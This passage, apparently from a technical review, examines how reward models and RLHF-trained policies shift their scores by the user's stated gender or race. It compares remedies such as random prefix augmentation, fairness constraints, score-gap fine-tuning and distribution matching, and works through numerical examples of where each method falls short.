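The boundary between the classes is partly a moral judgement, as Demir and colleagues acknowledge. A model trained with one of their modified objectives gave a man and a woman similar explanations of mortgages, but told only the woman that a fixed rate was the safer choice, because women have lower average incomes and more career interruptions. The stronger argument is against this advice, because the user's own income and job security matter far more and the model could have asked about them. Someone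 could still defend it as useful information about risk.

Personalized reward models are meant to use that kind of information, on the grounds that two good answers can suit different people and a single score for everyone hides real disagreement. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests them with 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the user wanted. For each question, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote one response that met those wishes and another that deliberately didn't. People rated how well the responses met the user's wishes on a five-point scale, giving the first kind about 4.9 and the second about 1.5.

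The best tested model, Gemini 3 Flash itself, chose the right response 75.94% of the time on its strongest subject, though being that model may have helped it. More importantly, the models had no information about the user's history in the main test, so this accuracy isn't evidence of successful personalization. Ma and colleagues suggest that users' wishes partly overlap with what most people like. The responses also differed somewhat in general quality, as the better ones had helpfulness ratings of about 4.9 and the others 4.3 to 4.6. Adding users' past questions to the input made standard reward models less accurate, because they hadn't learned to use such information.

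If personalized reward models improve, a difference in average scores between men and women will be even harder to interpret, because it could reflect what individual users asked for. A fairer test would keep a user's history and stated wishes fixed and change only the group label. For example, if a user has always preferred short answers, changing "man" to "woman" shouldn't make a long answer score higher than a short one.

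## Can the shift be removed?

Retraining can greatly reduce the shift. When Kumar and colleagues trained a reward model on answers with randomly assigned identity labels, its preference between "I am a woman." and "I am a man." almost disappeared. The improvement was smaller for labels that weren't in the training data, however. Some other remedies made the reward model noticeably worse at scoring answers.

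### Randomly assigned labels

Kumar and colleagues used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. For each comparison in the preference data, they drew three random pairs of prefixes from the gender list or the race list. For each pair, they put one prefix on the preferred answer and the other on the rejected answer, left the human verdict unchanged, and added the altered comparison to the training set. They then trained Llama 2 7B as before.

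Placing identity labels at random in the training data should remove the shift, because a randomly placed label carries no information about which answer people preferred. Suppose the preferred answer leads by 0.8, and the reward model adds 1.0 to any answer labelled "woman". With the label on the preferred answer, the lead is 1.8 and the training loss is 0.15. With the label on the rejected answer, the lead is −0.2 and the loss is 0.80. If both placements are equally common, the average loss is 0.48, compared with 0.37 for a model that ignores the label. Because the loss function is convex, a bonus always raises the loss more when it goes to the rejected answer than it lowers the loss when it goes to the preferred one, so training pushes the bonus towards zero.

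Before augmentation, swapping the gender labels between two pieces of legal advice changed accuracy by 15 points. Augmented training made the accuracy deviations much smaller, and the winrate deviations between named groups were close to zero, "within one standard deviation". Without prefixes, the augmented model was about as accurate as the ordinary reward model.

But the augmented models clearly preferred answers with no prefix. If this holds on the Reddit forums, where ordinary training had put unlabelled answers last, augmentation reversed that preference instead of removing it. Kumar and colleagues see the change as a sign that the model can distinguish necessary from extraneous information. Random placement of prefixes doesn't explain the preference for no prefix, because if the draws include the empty prefix, that preference should shrink to zero too. The winrate probably overstates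 the problem, since the small accuracy deviations suggest that the penalty for the extra sentence is tiny.

Kumar and colleagues checked whether the remedy transfers by training on race prefixes and testing on gender prefixes, then doing the reverse. Accuracy deviations were much lower than without augmentation, but higher than when the training and test prefixes matched. The winrates fell between those of the base language model and those of the ordinary reward model, so some preference between groups probably remained. This was an easy test of transfer because every prefix has the form "I am ...". A model could pass by learning to discount short sentences that begin with "I am", and still reward phrasing such as "As a woman, I'd suggest...".

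The method assumes that a label never changes which answer people prefer. That is reasonable for advice about a rental deposit, but less so when someone asks what it is like to be the only black employee in an office, because readers have good reason to prefer an answer from someone who has had that experience.

### Penalizing a feature can go too far

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) targets length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness instead of demographic labels. For each feature, the researchers took comparisons in which neither answer had it and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained reward models to prefer the original preferred answer. This augmentation is one-sided because the feature appears only in the losing answers of the new examples.

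After the reward models were trained against these features, the average gap between how often models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models' average disagreement with the majority of human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had chosen lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so the training overcorrected. The two increases are uncertain because there were only 100 human-judged pairs per feature, but overcorrection is a plausible explanation.

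One-sided augmentation would be risky for identity labels because the developer has to know the direction of the shift first, which differs between reward models. Random placement works without this knowledge.

### Constraints on group averages

A developer can also leave the preference data alone and change the training objective. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) attaches a sensitive attribute, such as gender, to each comparison, and can also attach an attribute that is allowed to matter, such as age. Let p be the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model gives to the human's choice.

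Training then has to keep the average p similar across groups, in one of three ways.

| Constraint | What must be nearly equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Average p |
| Equalized odds | Average p where the model ranks the answers correctly, and average p where it ranks them incorrectly |
| Counterfactual fairness | Average p at each level of the allowed attribute, such as within each age group |

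If the average p is 0.80 for men and 0.70 for women, the demographic parity gap is 0.10. Training adds a penalty for gaps above a chosen tolerance, and the penalty's weight grows while the gap exceeds that tolerance. To save work, Choi and colleagues compare every group with one reference group. With nine groups, this takes eight comparisons instead of 36, but two groups that are each within 0.05 of the reference can still be 0.10 apart.

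The name "counterfactual fairness" is misleading here because the constraint compares averages over different people, rather than checking whether a person's result stays the same when their group is changed.

None of the three constraints directly limits a prefix shift. A reward model could add 1.0 to every answer labelled "woman" and still satisfy all three if the two answers in each training comparison had the same label, because the bonus would cancel in p. The bonus would affect p only when a "woman" answer was compared with a "man" answer. Choi and colleagues didn't run a prefix test, so their results are indirect evidence at best.

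The reward models were trained on PRISM, which contains preferences from people with known demographics, and tested on BBQ. The table shows their BBQ bias scores on questions that don't contain enough information to answer. A score of zero means no stereotyping.

| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
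| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in all nine cases, and accuracy on these questions never dropped by more than 1.3 points. But the "original" column is the language model before any reward training. There is no comparison with a reward model trained on PRISM without constraints, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the constraints and how much from ordinary training on this data.

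On the questions that do contain the answer, Gemma's bias score went from −0.81 to −1.01 under demographic parity. Choi and colleagues mark lower scores as better, but a negative score means the model's choices go against the stereotype, so this change moved Gemma slightly further from neutral.

### Does a fairer reward model produce a fairer policy?

Choi and colleagues present a theorem that says it does, up to a small error. It compares two policies that start from the same model and have the same penalty β for drifting away from it. One learns from a constrained reward model and the other from an unconstrained one. The proof assumes that training finds the ideal policy, in which an answer's probability is proportional to

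(starting probability) × e^(score / β)

It then assumes that a smaller gap between groups in the reward model always leads to a smaller gap in the policy. This isn't true in general, because the starting model may have its own gap that the unconstrained reward model happens to offset.

Suppose a question has two answers, and the starting model gives the better one to 40% of women and 60% of men. People prefer the better answer 90% of the time when a woman asks and 80% of the time when a man asks. An unconstrained reward model learns these figures, while one that satisfies demographic parity predicts 85% for both. With β = 1, training multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the better answer by the reward model's odds that people prefer it.

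| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Policy trained with the unconstrained reward model | 86% | 86% | 0 points |
| Policy trained with the constrained reward model | 79% | 89% | 10 points |

The constrained reward model is fairer by its own measure but produces the less fair policy. By the theorem, it would have produced the fairer policy if the starting model had treated women and men alike, so a developer would need to test the starting model before relying on this guarantee. The BBQ results don't show whether the constraint makes the policy fairer, because they come from reward models that picked the answers directly.

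### Pulling the scores together

Li and colleagues take a finished reward model and fine-tune it on the kind of answers that revealed its bias. They use pairs of answers to one controversial question, which GPT-4o wrote as members of different groups and which the reward model had scored differently. Fine-tuning minimizes:

(1 − λ) × average of (S(A) − S(B))² + λ × (distance from the original weights)²

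The first term pulls the two scores together, and the second keeps the model close to the original. The second term is necessary because with λ = 0, a reward model could minimize the loss by giving every answer the same score, which would remove the shift but leave the model unable to rank answers.

| Measure | RM-Gemma-2B before | After | RM-LLaMA-3.2-3B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared score gap | 0.534 | 0.078 | 2.671 | 0.447 |
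| Average gap in agreement between groups (points) | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Chat | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Harder chat | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Safety | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

The squared gap fell by 85% for one model and 83% for the other, but multiplying every score by 0.4 would have cut it by 84% without changing any rankings. The gap in agreement is better evidence because it depends only on rankings, and it fell by more than 40%.

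Even that figure needs care, because a reward model that guessed at random would agree with every group half the time and have no gap. These models did lose 3 to 11 points on every general test, but Li and colleagues also report that agreement rose for groups the models had matched poorly, which random guessing wouldn't produce. They chose λ by comparing results on the test data, so the published figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

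The method itself may cause the loss of quality. If some of GPT-4o's answers are better than others, forcing their scores to match trains the reward model to ignore differences in quality as well as perspective. Squaring the gap also removes its sign, so the result can't show whether answers written as a white person still score higher than those written as a Black person.

### Matching whole distributions of scores

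Pairs of matched answers can be hard to produce. It is easy to swap "woman" for "man", but much harder to turn a 100-word answer into an equally good 50-word one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, avoid the need for pairs by penalizing any difference between the distribution of scores for examples with an irrelevant attribute and the distribution for those without it. They measure the difference with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that can detect differences in spread as well as in the average:

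training loss + λ × (sum of the discrepancies between groups)

For an attribute such as length, they sort answers into bins and compare every pair of bins.

In an experiment similar to the prefix test, Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. If nothing else separated the answers, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would learn a bonus of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, for that opening. They report that their penalty reduces reliance on such shortcuts, and they also apply it to demographic discrimination.

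They acknowledge that matching distributions is necessary for a reward model to ignore an attribute, but not sufficient. For example, suppose a model adds 0.5 to "woman" answers on legal questions and subtracts 0.5 on workplace questions, and does the opposite for "man" answers. If the two topics are equally common and the answers equally good, both labels have the same distribution of scores, so the penalty is zero even though swapping the label changes every score by one point.

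The method can also create a bias. If the women on a forum write better answers, a reward model that judged only quality would give those answers higher scores on average. Making the score distributions equal would then mean marking the women's answers down. A second version of the method reduces this risk by comparing preferred answers only with preferred answers and rejected ones only with rejected ones. A later approach, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, splits the model's internal representation into a part that determines the reward and a part for irrelevant attributes such as length.

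### Changing the policy's training instead

Demir and colleagues change how the policy learns from the reward model's scores, without changing the reward model itself. Two of their methods use a simple program that swaps demographic words. For example, it turns "The female patient should schedule a follow-up. She can call her doctor tomorrow" into the same advice about a male patient, but it doesn't change phrases such as "Black Friday".

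In reward symmetrization, the reward model scores an answer under its own prompt, then scores the swapped copy under the other group's prompt. The policy's reward is the average of the two scores. An answer that scores well only under its own prompt therefore gets a lower reward, and any constant the reward model adds to all scores under one prompt cancels in GRPO. But averaging doesn't penalize the gap between the two scores. An answer with scores of 10 and 2 averages 6, so it beats an answer that scores 5 under both prompts. The policy trained this way used fewer stereotypes than one trained with ordinary GRPO, but it added whole paragraphs of unrequested remarks about race or gender. Demir and colleagues suspect that such remarks score well under both prompts.

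Reward expectation matching penalizes the gap between the average rewards of two sets of answers. In its basic form, it compares the average for answers to the female prompt with the average for answers to the male prompt, which share no common scale. The improved form compares both sets under one prompt, so any constant that belongs to that prompt cancels:

gap under the female prompt = average score of the answers to women − average score of the answers to men, with the gendered words swapped

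The method calculates the same kind of gap under the male prompt and tries to shrink both.

It does this by adjusting the reward for each answer. Suppose the gap under the female prompt is 0.6, and one answer to a woman scores 1.0 above the others in its group. With the strength set to 0.1, the method takes 0.1 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.06 off that answer's standardized reward. It also raises the reward for answers to men that would have scored well if a woman had asked. Doubling the strength to 0.2 further narrowed the gap in yes-or-no decisions on DiscrimEval but lowered the general reward and the judges' scores.

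At the chosen strength, the policy earned about as much general reward as under ordinary GRPO, and judges gave it the highest scores for consistency. Its remaining faults were mostly unnecessary comments and disclaimers, not different advice. However, the method can miss unequal treatment when average rewards are equal. For example, it won't correct a policy that gives technical answers to men and reassuring answers to women if both earn the same average reward under each prompt.

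Demir and colleagues also tried to match the policy's word choices directly by penalizing differences between its next-word probabilities under the two prompts. This worked well on multiple-choice tests but badly on open-ended answers. When a white person asked how to reach a savings goal, the policy answered that race has no bearing on it. Its answer to a Black person was much the same, but added a recommendation for Black-led financial institutions and a claim that Black people who save regularly reach their goals 70% faster than those who don't. The policy's next-word probabilities under the two prompts were nearly identical when the preceding text was the same, but one different phrase early in an answer changes what is likely to follow, so the answers become increasingly different.

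None of the methods restored the starting model's invariance. On DiscrimEval, the gap between groups grew during training with every method, though less than with ordinary GRPO. However, the starting model had so little bias that it was an unusually strict standard, and it wasn't very helpful. The DiscrimEval figures may also understate the remaining bias, because gaps in opposite directions cancel when averaged over the scenarios.

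A more realistic test included prompts where the group should affect the answer, and corrected rewards only for prompts where it shouldn't. The judges still rated the corrected policies above ordinary GRPO. But the DiscrimEval gap ended at the same level as under ordinary GRPO, and the improved form of reward expectation matching did worse on questions that call for different treatment.

### What a developer has to know in advance

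| Method | Information about groups | Information about wording | When may the group matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix augmentation | A list of groups to name | The exact prefixes | Never |
| Choi and colleagues' constraints | The group for each comparison | None | Only through an allowed attribute such as age |
| Li and colleagues' fine-tuning | Pairs of answers attributed to different groups | None | Never, for the paired answers |
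| Wang and colleagues' penalty | The attribute's value for each example | None | Never |
| Demir and colleagues' matching | Pairs of prompts that name different groups | A list of words to swap | Wherever a reviewer decides that it should |

Prefix augmentation is the easiest method to apply because it needs no information about real people, but someone has to think of the wordings. The methods that don't depend on wording need demographic data, which developers often lack and may have good reasons not to collect. Choi and colleagues suggest inferring a missing attribute from the prompt, but if a language model infers someone's gender from their writing, its stereotypes will affect the correction.

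The guarantees are also weakest for small groups. In Choi and colleagues' analysis, the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the smallest group's size, so halving the error for a group with 50 comparisons would require 200 in total.

Only Demir and colleagues decide question by question whether a difference is warranted. This is the most sensible approach for labels in the user's message, but it also takes the most work.

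### Why a smaller average isn't enough

Suppose a reward model's winrate deviation for "woman" over "man" goes from +0.40 to −0.20 after retraining. The average magnitude has halved, but the model now favours men. The results for lists and flattery suggest that this kind of overcorrection is a real risk.

An average over several prefix pairs can mislead in the same way. On legal advice, the three gender comparisons had an average magnitude of 0.441 before augmentation. If augmented training removed the preference between "woman" and "man" but made an answer with no prefix beat either of them 95% of the time, the average would be (0 + 0.45 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.30. The drop would look like a modest improvement in one bias, even though one preference had vanished and another had reversed.

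The wording of the labels matters as much as the sign of the shift. A reward model trained on thousands of randomly placed copies of "I am a woman." may have learned only that this particular sentence is uninformative, so testing it on the same sentence doesn't show whether it ignores other wordings. A better test would train on some wordings and hold out others, such as "As a woman, I'd suggest..." or "Speaking as a mother of two". It would then report the signed deviation for each pair of groups before and after training, along with the change in accuracy when the labels are on competing answers. Kumar and colleagues' test of transfer between race and gender comes closest to this, and their method worked less well there.

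The test should also include indirect cues, such as dialect. A reward model that has learned to ignore "I am black." may still give lower scores to answers in African American Language, and a program that swaps listed words can't detect that.
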